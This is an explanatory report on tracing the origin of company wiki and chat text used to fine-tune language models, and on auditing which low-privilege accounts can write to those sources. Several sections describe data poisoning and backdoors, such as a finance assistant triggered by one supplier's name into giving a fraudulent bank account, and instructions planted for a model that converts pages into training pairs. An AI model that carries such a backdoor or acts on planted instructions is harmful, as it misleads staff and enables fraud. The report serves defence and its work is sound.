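# Tracing fine-tuning data from internal wikis and chat, and the risk of instructions planted by low-privilege users

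## What is taken from wikis and chat for fine-tuning, and why does its origin matter?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It follows pretraining, in which the model gains general language ability from a very large and varied body of text. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning as a way to improve a model's performance, add capabilities or steer its behaviour. Companies fine-tune because the public text used to train a general model contains almost nothing about their own product names, procedures and past breakdowns. That knowledge is in internal wikis, which are web pages that staff write and edit together, and in workplace chat systems such as Slack and Microsoft Teams.

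Most employees can write in internal wikis and chat, and contractors, guests and automated accounts often can too, so the origin of a training text is a security question. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who wrote it and what happened to it afterwards. Data poisoning is putting text into training data to change how the trained model behaves. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) lists data poisoning among the risks that company lawyers should know about.

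If a poisoned model misbehaves all the time, somebody will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to catch because it is a learned behaviour that appears only when a certain cue, the trigger, is present. For example, a finance assistant might answer correctly for months and give a wrong bank account only when a question names one particular supplier. Testers who never type that supplier's name won't see the fault. An attacker may need to plant only a small amount of text; 250 documents were enough in an experiment that Anthropic and its partners published in 2025.

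A planted instruction is text that someone places in a source so that a model trained on it, or a model preparing the training data, will act on it. Someone with a low-privilege account can plant one. Such an account has only ordinary or restricted rights, and might belong to a junior employee, contractor, guest, bot or AI agent with no authority over model training.

### How text becomes behaviour

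Companies fine-tune on internal text in two main ways. In continued pretraining, they train the model on raw text, such as whole wiki pages, by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). For a page with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{page}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that does in fact come next. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, so the method can take in a large amount of a company's unlabelled text. *DACIP-RC* (2025), a paper on models for business conversations, notes a cost: a model may improve on the company's subject matter and get worse at generalising across other language tasks.

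Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a request $q$ and the answer $a$ that the model should give. The loss usually counts only the tokens of the answer:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Neither formula has a term for who wrote the text. Unless the engineers weight some sources above others, a token from a guest account counts as much as one from the head of security.

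A model fine-tuned on chat picks up writing habits as well as facts. In *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages*, Willison (2023) describes how Ross Lazerowitz spent $83.20 fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 140,000 of his own Slack messages, about 10.4 million tokens. When he asked the model for a 500-word blog post, it replied, "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning". Nobody had planted that reply. People at work often answer a request by promising to do it later, and the training rewarded that answer. This is one anecdote about an old model, but it shows how a pattern spread across many innocent messages can override the plain meaning of a request.

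### The path from page to model

Fine-tuning data may come from a section of the wiki, a set of chat channels, or a queue of support tickets. People keep editing and deleting material there while the engineers prepare their dataset.

A connector, the software that copies pages or messages out of a wiki or chat system, then collects the text. It usually logs in with its own account, so it can copy whatever that account may read, which can be far more than the project needs. It produces a snapshot, the fixed copy of a source that the engineers use for training. The snapshot includes any errors present when it was made. If somebody damages a page at noon and a colleague repairs it at one o'clock, a copy made at half past twelve still contains the damage.

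Engineers then filter the text. They remove empty and outdated pages, personal details and duplicates, because repeated text has more influence on the model. These filters mostly check form. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which adapts a model to industrial purchasing, warns that fluent text may still be wrong about its subject, and this is a greater concern when a page's author wants it to get through the filters.

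The text is now nearly ready for continued pretraining, but supervised fine-tuning needs question-and-answer pairs, which engineers commonly have a second language model write from the pages. *WixQA* (2025) describes this process for the public help centre of Wix, a website-building company. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one pair for each of 6,221 articles, using a different prompt for each of three article types, and kept a link from every pair to its article. Two experts then judged a random sample of 250 pairs, and the team checked the whole set by hand for formatting errors and inconsistencies. The sample covered 4% of the articles, so any single bad article had about a 96% chance of being left out of it. A planted instruction could first take effect during this conversion, because the model writing the pairs processes the full text of each page.

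Some pipelines rewrite the source before they make training pairs from it. *LLM-Friendly Knowledge Representation for Customer Support* (2025) reformats a company's internal support knowledge and generates synthetic training data for smaller models. Others train on past exchanges with the assistant. In *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025), engineers working on an assistant for chip-design software generated questions and answers from technical documents. They also refined past users' questions and the assistant's replies and added them to the training set. This means a person who has no right to edit any document can still get text into the next model's training data by asking the assistant a question.

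Then the engineers train the model, typically passing over the whole dataset more than once. *Before the Ticket* (2026) describes this process at a supercomputing centre's support desk, where the team fine-tuned a model on 11,244 examples from resolved tickets. During the third pass, the loss on the training tickets kept falling, to about 0.70, while the loss on 600 tickets held back for checking rose to between 1.17 and 1.18. The model had begun to memorise particular resolutions, so the team stopped the run and used an earlier version, from roughly the end of the second pass. Memorisation is more familiar as a threat to confidentiality, but it also means that the wording of a single ticket can affect the model.

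### Companies that have done it

The clearest public account of training on an internal wiki dates from June 2024, when Meta described a system that helps its engineers find the code change behind a breakdown. A search step narrows thousands of recent changes to a few hundred, which a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters then ranks. The model receives at most 20 changes at a time and picks five, repeating the process until only five are left.

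Meta began with continued pretraining on "limited and approved internal wikis, Q&As, and code". It then did supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of Llama 2's original instruction data, more internal material and about 5,000 examples from past investigations. Each of these examples gave what engineers knew at the start, such as the title and observed impact, along with 2 to 20 candidate changes and the true cause. Meta used further examples to train the model to produce ranked lists. In tests on past investigations, the true cause was among the model's five suggestions 42% of the time.

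Meta says fine-tuning contributed most to that figure, but it published no separate result for the wiki stage, so outsiders cannot tell how much the wikis contributed. Meta chose which wikis to use and describes them as "limited and approved", but its account doesn't include the selection criteria or a list of the people who could edit those wikis after approval.

Newer cases are less well documented. Land O'Lakes, the American dairy cooperative, tuned a copy of Microsoft's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 for its work on butter recipes. According to Bersin (2026), in *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning*, the training data consisted of thousands of internal documents, along with Teams messages and Outlook emails that employees had written during that work. The account comes from a Microsoft product manager, who said the tuned model was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-5.5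 and ten times as cost-efficient. Bersin's own firm is a Microsoft partner, so the performance claim should be treated with caution. The description of the data is more useful here because it is one of the most direct public examples of a company using chat as training text.

Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced a service in June that trains models inside a customer's own protected environment. Microsoft already offered a simpler product for tuning on company data, Copilot Tuning. Under Frontier Tuning, the finished model inherits the access controls of its data, so only people who could see the data may use the model. The announcement includes no rule about who could have written the data.

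Mistral AI, the French developer, sells a similar service called Forge for training on internal documentation, code and operational records, and names ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency among its partners. But much corporate fine-tuning uses other records. Microsoft AI's featured customers include AT&T (mobile-network analysis), Woven by Toyota (its history of code fixes) and Alaska Airlines (aircraft reports). *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how one company tuned the open model Qwen3-32B partly on the requests that more than 200 internal applications sent to its models. Some companies do train on their wikis, and vendors now make it easy, but the general popularity of fine-tuning doesn't show that most do.

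### Archives whose authors have gone

In 2026 a market grew up in which companies train on messages written by other companies' staff. Forbes described the trade in April, in a report quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. When the transcription company cielo24 closed, its chief executive sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and tickets from the task tracker Jira. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds down startups, arranged the sale. TechSpot, citing Forbes, reports that SimpleClosure had handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. By October the number of deals on its marketplace, Asset Hub, had passed 150, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

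The largest known sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that a bankruptcy judge approved Google's $10 million purchase in November and that Google intends to train AI models on the data. Smalley gives its size as 100 million emails and half a billion Teams messages, but SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a court filing with 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items.

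A company that trains on its own wiki can ask whoever wrote a strange page what it means, but the buyer of a closed company's archive cannot, because the employees have scattered and the buyer may not even learn who they were. In *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026), SimpleClosure tells founders that their assets are worth most while "the team can answer questions", and that most of the value is beyond recovery once the company has closed. SimpleClosure also removes personal details from every dataset before licensing it. Google promised to de-identify the Spirit data under an independent assessor's review and never to attempt to re-identify anyone. These are sensible protections for the employees, but they also remove the names that an investigator would want if a message turned out to be malicious, unless the process leaves a consistent pseudonym for each writer.

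Some of this material has uses other than the two kinds of fine-tuning described above. Surge AI, a data company, buys archives to build practice environments in which AI agents attempt tasks and learn from the outcome. Outsiders do not know how much real archives improve models; Newsroom America reports that no company has released a test comparing them with the alternatives. Buyers have nonetheless begun to seek archives from firms that are still in business. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes brokers offering companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million for documents, emails, Slack messages and tickets.

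### Training and retrieval

Many workplace assistants use wiki pages and chat without training on them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, or retrieval), software searches the company's documents when a user asks a question and adds the best matches to the model's input, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Fin, a customer-service assistant, fetches 40 documents, reorders them by relevance and passes on perhaps the top 5 to 10.

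According to *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private*, Slack's AI features use off-the-shelf models that receive only messages the requesting user can already see, and Slack does not train large language models on customer data. Slack chose this design because its engineers judged that they could not guarantee strongly enough that a model trained on one customer's messages would not reveal them to another. Under Slack's *Privacy Principles*, models that do not generate text, such as those that recommend channels and emoji, do learn from customer data unless the customer opts out. Neither document covers what a customer might do with its own messages after exporting them.

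Retrieval and training differ here mainly in the effect of fixing a bad page once someone finds it. With retrieval, staff can correct or delete the page, and the next search reflects the change. Slack also invalidates a stored summary when its data-loss controls remove a message used in it. With training, correcting the wiki doesn't change the model, and Norris and colleagues caution that "untraining" a model can be difficult. *IndustryLLM* therefore recommends using retrieval instead of training for facts that change often or need a traceable source.

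Retrieval is also exposed to planted text, since a malicious page can mislead the model for as long as the search keeps finding it. A system can also combine retrieval with fine-tuning. The support assistant in *Before the Ticket* retrieves from its user guides and queries a model trained on tickets in parallel, then merges the answers, so a wrong sentence in the result could have come from either one.

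### The open wiki as training data

A wiki open to all staff is useful because many people can write in it. An engineer who discovers at night that a recovery command no longer works can fix the page immediately, without asking permission. Readers tolerate the occasional bad edit because they can see who made it and when, ask that person about it, or change it back. Training removes this record of who wrote what and when. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* promises customers that "Your institutional knowledge becomes part of the model", but the same process also takes in whatever else people wrote on the pages. An employee who would have doubted a contractor's unreviewed note then sees its content presented as an answer from the company's official assistant.

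Preventing most people from editing the wiki would lower the risk but make the wiki less useful. Training only on a small approved set, as Meta did, gives up much of what made the source attractive. How far a company should restrict editing or training data depends on numbers, which will be illustrated with a hypothetical company.

The company has 3,000 employees, 400 contractors and guests, and 60 bots, each with an account. Its wiki holds 120,000 pages. Its engineers selected 30,000 of them, a quarter, and had a language model turn those into 40,000 question-and-answer pairs for supervised fine-tuning. An average selected page yields one and a third pairs, or about 0.003% of the dataset. Contractors, guests and bots hold 460 of the 3,460 accounts, about 13%, and counting junior employees would raise the share of low-privilege accounts. One person spending two minutes on each pair would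 need more than 1,300 hours, roughly eight months of full-time work, to read them all, and would see the model's text rather than the original page or its author.

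## How can a training example be traced back to its page, author and revision?

A reviewer who finds a strange answer among the example company's 40,000 question-and-answer pairs will want to know which page it came from and who wrote that page. The pair's text is little help, because a language model reworded the page to produce it. The reviewer needs a record of the source that the pipeline kept as it ran. Keeping this record takes little effort, but it is slow and sometimes impossible to rebuild a year later.

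### One complete record

Suppose that pair 27,314 asks who confirms a supplier's new bank details, and the answer is the accounts team, on extension 4410. A full record for this invented pair might look like this:

| Field | Value | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Pair 27,314, dataset of 3 September 2026 | Finds the exact training text |
| Source system | Company wiki, finance space | Two systems may use the same page number |
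| Page ID | 48151 | Titles change |
| Revision | 37 | The page may change after capture |
| Passage | "Who to call", second sentence | Narrows the search from a page to a sentence |
| Writers' accounts | E-1107 (revision 12); C-0291 for the number 4410 (revision 31) | Separates the writers from the last editor |
| Roles when writing | Finance employee; contractor | People change jobs |
| Last editor | E-0452, payroll manager | Explains the name on the page |
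| Times of writing | 9 May 2024; 14 March 2026 | Links the edits to other events |
| Time of capture | 1 September 2026, 02:13 UTC | Shows which edits the snapshot could contain |
| Content hashes | One each for the captured page, the cleaned passage and the pair | Reveal any later change |
| Connector | Version 2.4.1, its account and its settings | Another version may extract different text |
| Filter decisions | Passed length check; kept in place of duplicate page 50223 | Shows what the filters removed and why |
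| Conversion | Model and version, prompt, settings | Separates the page's errors from the model's |

The company should save the role and permissions the writer had when they wrote the text, because staff directories usually show only current roles. If the contractor joins the finance team in June, a directory search in December will make the March edit look like an employee's.

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. The standard SHA-256 method produces a fingerprint 64 characters long, and changing one comma in the text produces a completely different one. Nobody can recover the text from its hash, so the company also needs to keep the snapshot. With the text saved at every stage, an investigator can see which stage introduced an error. If the captured page has 4410 and the pair has 4401, the error came from the conversion model, not the contractor.

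Records for all 40,000 pairs, at about two kilobytes each, would take up about 80 megabytes, so there is no need to leave out fields to save space.

### Lineage as a graph

A table suits one example, but the links between examples and pages form a graph. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, has a vocabulary for such graphs called PROV. Gil and Miles (2013) explain its three main terms in *PROV Model Primer*. An entity is a thing, such as a document or dataset. An activity uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity.

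In PROV, every revision is a new entity, so revisions 31 and 37 of page 48151 are recorded separately, each derived from the revision before it. PROV can also link both to the page in general. This avoids a common mistake in home-made records, which is to store only a link to the page, even though its text can change.

PROV's arrows run from the present to the past, so the path back from the example pair is:

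pair 27,314 → conversion run → cleaned passage → filtering run → captured page → connector run → revision 37 → revision 31 → edit by C-0291

One pair can have several parent pages. An engineer may give the conversion model two related pages at once, or a filter may merge duplicates, in which case the graph should also include the removed copy. Wiki software can also display one page inside another. If 200 selected pages display the same contact list and each yields the average of one and a third pairs, the people who write that list could affect about 270 pairs.

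Investigators trace the graph backwards from a bad answer to find its writers. Once they find a bad edit, they trace forwards to every pair derived from it. A spreadsheet with only one "source" column makes the forward search unreliable because it omits a pair's second and third sources.

The documentation for prov, a Python library for these records, describes provenance as somebody's account of what happened, not as absolute truth, and two accounts may conflict. For example, a wiki's history might list a bot as the writer of a paragraph while the bot's log lists an employee. The company should keep both accounts and note where each came from.

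### The last editor and the other writers

Wikis commonly show the name of whoever last edited a page. On page 48151 that is the payroll manager, who fixed a typing error in a different section from the one with the extension number. It would be unfair to blame her if the number is wrong, and dangerous to trust it because she is senior.

Comparing each revision with the previous one doesn't fully solve this. If somebody deletes a paragraph and the manager restores it, a simple comparison credits her with all of it. The same can happen when she moves a paragraph to a distant part of the page. Flöck and Acosta (2014), in *WikiWho*, introduced an algorithm that handles both cases by checking each revision against all the earlier ones:

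1. It splits the new revision into paragraphs and sentences and looks for identical ones anywhere in the page's history.
2. Words in a matching paragraph or sentence keep their original authors, even if the text had been missing for years.
3. It compares whatever is left word by word and credits the current editor with the words that are new.

In *TokTrack*, Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta (2017) ran WikiWho on all of English Wikipedia. For each word or punctuation mark, they stored the revision in which it first appeared and every revision that removed or restored it. They report that WikiWho identifies the right author for 95% of words in tests, against about 50% for an older system, WikiTrust, on a small sample. At 95% accuracy, a 300-word page would have about 15 words attributed to the wrong person, so an investigator should read the revision before accusing anyone.

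The computation is modest for a company. Processing Wikipedia's 5.3 million articles, with 451 million revisions, took about 25 days on one machine with 20 processor cores. If the example company's 120,000 pages averaged as many revisions as Wikipedia's articles, the same machine would finish in about 14 hours.

Tracking whole sentences gives results that are easier to read. Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, did this for French Wikipedia, giving each sentence a lasting identifier and logging when someone added, reworded, moved or deleted it. The method treats two sentences $a$ and $b$ as versions of the same one if their distance is at most 0.5, where

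$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{2M(a,b)}{|a| + |b|}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of matching characters, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the sentences' lengths. Deleting "not" from "Do not pay an invoice without a purchase order." reverses the sentence's meaning but gives a distance of only 0.04. The record has to include every rewording, because keeping only the sentence's first author would hide the person who made that change.

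Joubert also leaves vandalism and its repair out of the sentence histories, which makes sense for a sociologist studying how people write together. A company that did the same would lose some of the most useful evidence, because the snapshot may contain the vandalized version.

Neither method tracks text between pages, so when an employee copies a contractor's page into a new one, the employee appears to have written all of it.

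### Chat messages

Some wiki pages are conversations in which many people comment on the same page. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016) used WikiWho to separate the individual posts in Wikipedia's debates over deleting articles. Chat messages already arrive separately, each with one sender and a time, but the sender alone often doesn't fully identify who wrote the text.

A connector that reads a Slack channel's ordinary history receives the current wording of each message, with a mark if somebody has edited it. Earlier wording and deleted messages are missing, and whether an administrator can recover them depends on the company's plan and retention settings. A connector that receives changes as they happen can save each version, but this means storing text that an employee chose to withdraw.

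A bot might copy complaints from a public web form into a support channel, where every message appears under the bot's trusted company account although customers wrote them. PROV can express this with its relation for one agent acting on behalf of another. The company needs the form's submission number or the bot's log to fill in that relation, because the chat message alone may not identify the customer.

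Trusted employees also paste text from people they know little about. An engineer might copy a guest's suggested command into the official recovery guide. The wiki correctly records that the engineer added it, but not that the guest wrote it. PROV has a relation for quotation, but people rarely fill it in, so the company has to search its other pages and messages for earlier copies of the passage. A match of 30 unusual words is good evidence of copying, but a match on a common phrase like "please restart the server and try again" is not. When text comes from a private email or an AI assistant's answer, there may be no earlier copy to find.

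The request and answer in a training pair can also have different writers, as when a guest asks a question and an engineer replies. The record should identify each writer separately, because fine-tuning usually trains the model to predict only the answer's words.

### What the connectors keep

Wiki software already stores much of the information needed to trace an example, but the connector that exports its pages may not request it. LlamaIndex, an open-source toolkit for connecting language models to data, has a reader for Confluence, a widely used company wiki. The source code in LlamaIndex's *Confluence* documentation attaches the title, ID, status and web address to each page, but not the revision number, author or time of editing. The code requests only the page's body, so the wiki doesn't send the revision number.

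Attachments also make text harder to trace. If the engineer switches them on, the reader extracts text from PDFs, Word files, images and saved emails and adds it to the end of the page's text, under the page's ID. A contract written by a supplier then looks like part of an employee's page. However, the reader reports each attachment's ID and name as it runs, so an engineer can write code to log them.

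LangChain, a similar toolkit, documents no option for keeping an author or revision number in its Confluence loader. By default, the loader stops after 1,000 pages, which is 3% of what the example company selected, and leaves out restricted and archived pages. Omitting restricted pages protects confidential material, but it also tilts the dataset towards pages that more people can access and often edit.

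LangChain's loader takes Confluence's raw storage format by default, while the LlamaIndex reader takes the rendered page that a visitor would see. A rendered page can contain text that Confluence has pulled in from another page with different writers, but the LlamaIndex record would give only the ID of the page that displayed it.

Some connectors do better, such as the Databricks connector to Confluence. Microsoft's reference for it lists version details for each page, including a number that increases as people edit the page. Someone with the page ID and that number can later look up who made the edit, as long as the wiki still has the page's history. Atlassian, which makes Confluence, includes the page ID and space in its export format, so engineers can at least match exported pages to other records.

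If a reader drops the revision number, engineers can make a small change so that it requests Confluence's version details along with the page text. Fetching them in a second request is riskier because somebody may edit the page in between.

Tracing a chat message requires at least the channel, the message's timestamp, the sender's account, any bot account and the time of the last edit. A loader that joins a whole channel into one document under the channel's name discards the record of who wrote each line, and no later step can recover it from the document alone.

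### Rebuilding missing records

Many companies will have an old dataset with no records, sometimes behind a model that is still in use. They can recover part of its history from the wiki, working in this order:

1. Make a fixed copy of the dataset and export every available revision of the source pages, before routine clean-ups delete more of them.
2. Run the original connector and cleaning code on all of those revisions. A small difference, such as an extra space, would otherwise prevent exact matches.
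3. Compute a hash for every cleaned revision and every training text, and link the ones that are identical.
4. For texts without a match, find revisions that share many short runs of words, then compare those candidates character by character. The shortlist is necessary because comparing every text with every revision would take far too long.
5. For question-and-answer pairs, search for details that the conversion model probably copied unchanged, such as extension numbers, product codes and commands. The order of the file may help too, since pipelines often write pairs in the order in which they read the pages.
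6. Run an authorship algorithm such as WikiWho on the matched pages, and attach a stated confidence to each result.

A training example can exactly match more than one revision of a page. Joubert found that 4.2% of revisions on French Wikipedia restored an earlier text exactly, so two or more revisions can share the same hash. The capture date often shows which revision the connector copied.

| Evidence | What the company can state | Confidence |
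|---|---|---|
| Exact match with one revision | The page and revision | Very high |
| Exact match with several revisions or pages | The text and a list of candidates | High for the text, lower for its source |
| Close match with one page | The probable page and a range of revisions | As measured on a checked sample |
| Generated pair that shares rare details with one page | A likely page | Usually moderate; needs its own sample |
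| No match | Origin unknown | None; treat it as text from an untrusted writer |

The company has to measure the error rates of the middle rows on its own data. Joubert chose the 0.5 threshold without calibrating it against examples with known answers, and the invoice sentence shows that a very close match can have the opposite meaning. The company can have people check 200 random matches from each row. If they find no errors, the true error rate in that row is probably below 1.5%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is then roughly three divided by the sample size.

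Some examples will stay in the last row whatever the company does, because exports generally leave out deleted pages and an attacker has an obvious reason to delete a page once the snapshot exists.

### Protecting the record, and what a signature proves

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend auditable records of what data developers used and where it came from, to help defend models against backdoors. An auditor can rely on such records only if nobody could rewrite them afterwards.

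A transformation log has one entry for each step, with the hashes of the step's input and output, the version of the code and the settings. To protect the order of the entries, each one can include the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two texts together. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. An insider who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should keep copies of the latest hash somewhere the insider can't alter. Write-once storage serves this purpose because it refuses to change or delete a file until a set date.

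A signed attestation is a statement about how a file was produced, signed with a secret key so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework, defines such statements for software. A connector could sign one for each snapshot, and checking the snapshot against it would reveal whether anyone had swapped the file before training.

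Signatures do not show that the content is safe. In June 2026, attackers spread the Miasma worm by publishing malicious versions of Red Hat's JavaScript packages on npm, the main public registry for such code. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions across 32 packages. The malware stole passwords and access keys, then tried to infect other packages that its victims maintained. Microsoft found that the malicious packages carried "authentic provenance signatures" because the attackers had published them through Red Hat's own build pipeline.

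*Miasma* (2026), by the cloud-security company Wiz, traces the attack to one employee's compromised GitHub account, which the attacker used to push changes that bypassed code review. It also reports valid SLSA attestations. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms the compromised account and the unauthorised changes but doesn't discuss the signatures. The evidence that the signatures were valid therefore comes from two outside investigators, one of which examined the malicious code in detail.

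The SLSA project had already addressed this problem after a related attack in May, which reached users through 84 malicious package files from TanStack, another JavaScript project. SLSA (2026) accepts that the attestations for those files were cryptographically valid, but disputes reports that they met its Build Level 3. That level requires strict separation between builds and prevents them from accessing the signing identity, and SLSA argues that a platform meeting it would have blocked the May attack. Npm's standard provenance reaches only Level 2.

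That defence is fair for TanStack, but Level 3 would probably have done less against Miasma. According to Wiz, the attackers used the stolen account to add their own build instructions, and SLSA acknowledges that Level 3 does not ensure that source code or build instructions are well-intentioned. A rule that rejected unreviewed changes would have addressed the attack more directly. SLSA's separate Source Track sets requirements for recording whether a change was reviewed and which identities were involved.

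Wikis are more vulnerable than either project. The Miasma attackers had to take over an employee's account, but a contractor with permission to edit page 48151 already has the access needed to change it. The connector could then sign a true statement that it copied revision 37 at 02:13, even if extension 4410 connects callers to a fraudster. The attestation should therefore also cover who wrote the passage, in what role, and whether anyone reviewed it.

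### Formats for dataset records

Several groups publish formats for describing datasets, mostly for passing information between organisations. The Data & Trust Alliance, an association of large companies, has standards that a purchasing or legal department can read, covering a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, describes files and their fields in a form that machine-learning software can load. SPDX and CycloneDX began as inventories of software components and now also cover datasets and AI models. They suit a company whose security team already uses them to track its software.

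These formats mainly describe a dataset as a whole, so even a complete description of the 40,000 pairs could leave out C-0291's edit. The company needs its own table with one or more rows for each example. It can record the table's location and hash in whichever format its partners use, and Croissant can also describe the table's columns.

### Records of what employees wrote

A record linking sentences to accounts is personal data about the account holders. Replacing names with codes such as C-0291 lowers the risk, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies because the company can look up the person behind each code. Rules differ elsewhere, although California's privacy law also covers employees.

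The GDPR requires a legal basis for keeping the record. Consent is usually a weak basis at work, since employees may not feel free to refuse. A company would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in security, which it has to weigh against the effect on staff. It must tell staff about the record and keep only what that purpose requires. Using authorship data to rank people by how much they write would be a new purpose and would need its own justification. Large-scale tracking may also require a formal impact assessment, and in Germany the works council generally has a say over systems capable of monitoring employees.

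Write-once storage conflicts with the limits on how long a company may keep personal data, and with an employee's right in some cases to have it erased. Companies usually reduce the conflict by splitting the record. The permanent part contains the account code and the role. A separate table links codes to names, and only a few investigators can open it. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the name but keeps the role, such as "contractor", so it can still count how many examples came from contractors.

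This doesn't make the data fully anonymous. A message about its writer's own project may identify them without a name, and anyone can test a guess at a short message by hashing the guess and comparing the hashes. Full snapshots contain far more of this text than the records do, so they need their own access list and deletion date. The company also has to consider the model when choosing that date, because once the snapshot is deleted, nobody can check a suspicious answer against the text behind it.

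## How do you find out which sources low-privilege accounts can write to?

A provenance record lists the accounts that wrote a training example. When a company chooses sources for its next dataset, it also needs to know which accounts could write to them, since an attacker may not have planted instructions yet. The permissions screen of a wiki or chat system shows only some of these accounts. For example, a contractor without permission to post in a channel may still be able to email text to it or get a bot to post there.

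### Effective write access as a graph

Effective write access means every way an account can get text into a source, whether by direct permission, group, link or integration. It is easiest to handle as a graph whose nodes are accounts, groups, roles, bots, email addresses, pages and channels. An arrow runs from A to B if A can use B's rights or put text into B. Two paths in such a graph might be:

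contractor → contractors' group → editing role in the engineering space → page

customer → support form → ticket bot → support channel → weekly summary page

The accounts with effective write access to a source $s$ are then

$$W(s) = \{a : \text{a path leads from } a \text{ to } s\}.$$

To find them, an auditor starts at the source and follows the arrows backwards until no new nodes appear. This takes little computation, even for the example company's 30,000 selected pages, because most pages in a space have the same permissions.

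A workable limit on the definition is to include a route only where text can pass without a person choosing to copy it. An employee who pastes a stranger's email into the wiki then counts as the writer of that text. If routes through employees were included, anyone with an email account would count as able to write to every source employees can edit.

An AI agent that reads incoming email and updates a project page selects what to copy, but wording in the email may influence the selection, and no person approves it. An auditor should therefore treat the agent like a bot and draw the path through it, from the email to the project page.

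### Confluence

According to Atlassian's *Change who can find content and what they can do with it*, a Confluence page is available to everyone with access to its space unless somebody restricts it. To edit the page, a person needs editing rights in the space, and the page's restrictions must not exclude them.

Restrictions on viewing a page also apply to the pages nested under it, but restrictions on editing don't. If the finance director restricts editing of "Payment procedures" to three people, everyone with editing rights in the finance space can still edit "Supplier contacts", the page nested under it. A manager who sees the lock on the upper page could easily assume it covers the whole section.

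According to Atlassian's *FAQ* on role-based access, a person's effective access combines the rights they have individually, through groups and teams, and through user classes. A user class is a group that Confluence maintains automatically, such as "All Confluence users". Atlassian's *What are user classes?* gives an example in which all users have the Collaborator role, which allows them to create and edit content. Listing one contractor as a Viewer then does not restrict them, because they are also a Collaborator. Even Viewers can comment, which matters if the connector copies comments.

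A space can be open to people who haven't logged in, which usually means anyone on the internet. They start with view-only access, but a space administrator can raise their access to Collaborator.

Atlassian's documentation is inconsistent about what guests can do. According to *What can guests see and do in Confluence?*, a guest belongs to one space and can by default view content, add pages, comment and attach files there. *Manage system operations* lists Viewer as the default role for guests, which would not let them add pages. The first page probably describes the older system of separate permissions, and the second the roles that are replacing it. Either way, the auditor has to check the site's own setting. *Manage system operations* also lists Admin as the default role for authorised apps in every new space, so an outside vendor's program may have far more power over a page than a guest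 does.

The administrators and managers of a space can later widen access beyond the company-wide default, according to Atlassian's *Set default access for all new spaces created*. The default alone therefore doesn't show which sources low-privilege accounts can write to.

### Slack

By default, members and guests of a Slack workspace can send messages and upload files. Members, but not guests, can also join any public channel. Any of the example company's 3,000 employees could therefore join a public channel, post one message and leave, so the channel's current member list doesn't include everyone who can write to it. A company can prevent this by limiting who may post in a channel. According to Slack's table of permissions by role, ordinary members can also install apps by default, so any employee can add a new automated writer unless the workspace's owners require approval.

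Slack Connect lets staff of different companies share a channel. Both types of invitation let outsiders post messages and add files, and the broader type also lets them invite other people. The host company can't list these writers in advance, because its partner decides whom to hire and assign to the project. An accurate audit would therefore list "anyone at the partner company" as able to write to the channel.

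### SharePoint

SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites and shared files, normally gives each site three groups: owners, members who can edit, and visitors who can only read. Libraries, folders and files follow the site's permissions until somebody gives one of them its own permissions. Later changes to the site's permissions then don't apply to it. If an administrator removes contractors from the site in June, they may still have access to a folder that got its own permissions in May.

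Sharing links are harder to spot because the people who hold them don't appear in the site's groups. An employee can usually create a link that lets anyone in the company edit a file, and some companies allow links that work for anyone at all. These links may still work years later. Each team in Microsoft Teams stores its files on a SharePoint site, so when a manager adds a guest to the team, the guest can usually edit its documents too.

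### Routes that the permissions screen leaves out

By default, every Slack member except guests can create an email address for a channel, according to Slack's *Manage incoming emails for your workspace or organisation*, and anyone who knows the address can then send text to the channel. Turning the feature off may not stop this, since members can still use a separate email app unless the owners restrict or remove it. Stanford University's *Important Changes to Slack Email Functionality* warns staff that Slack has discontinued its original email app but that existing installations may continue to work. According to the University of Michigan's *Slack* support page, the university accepts such emails only from four of its own domains. This keeps out most strangers but still leaves a very large group of possible writers.

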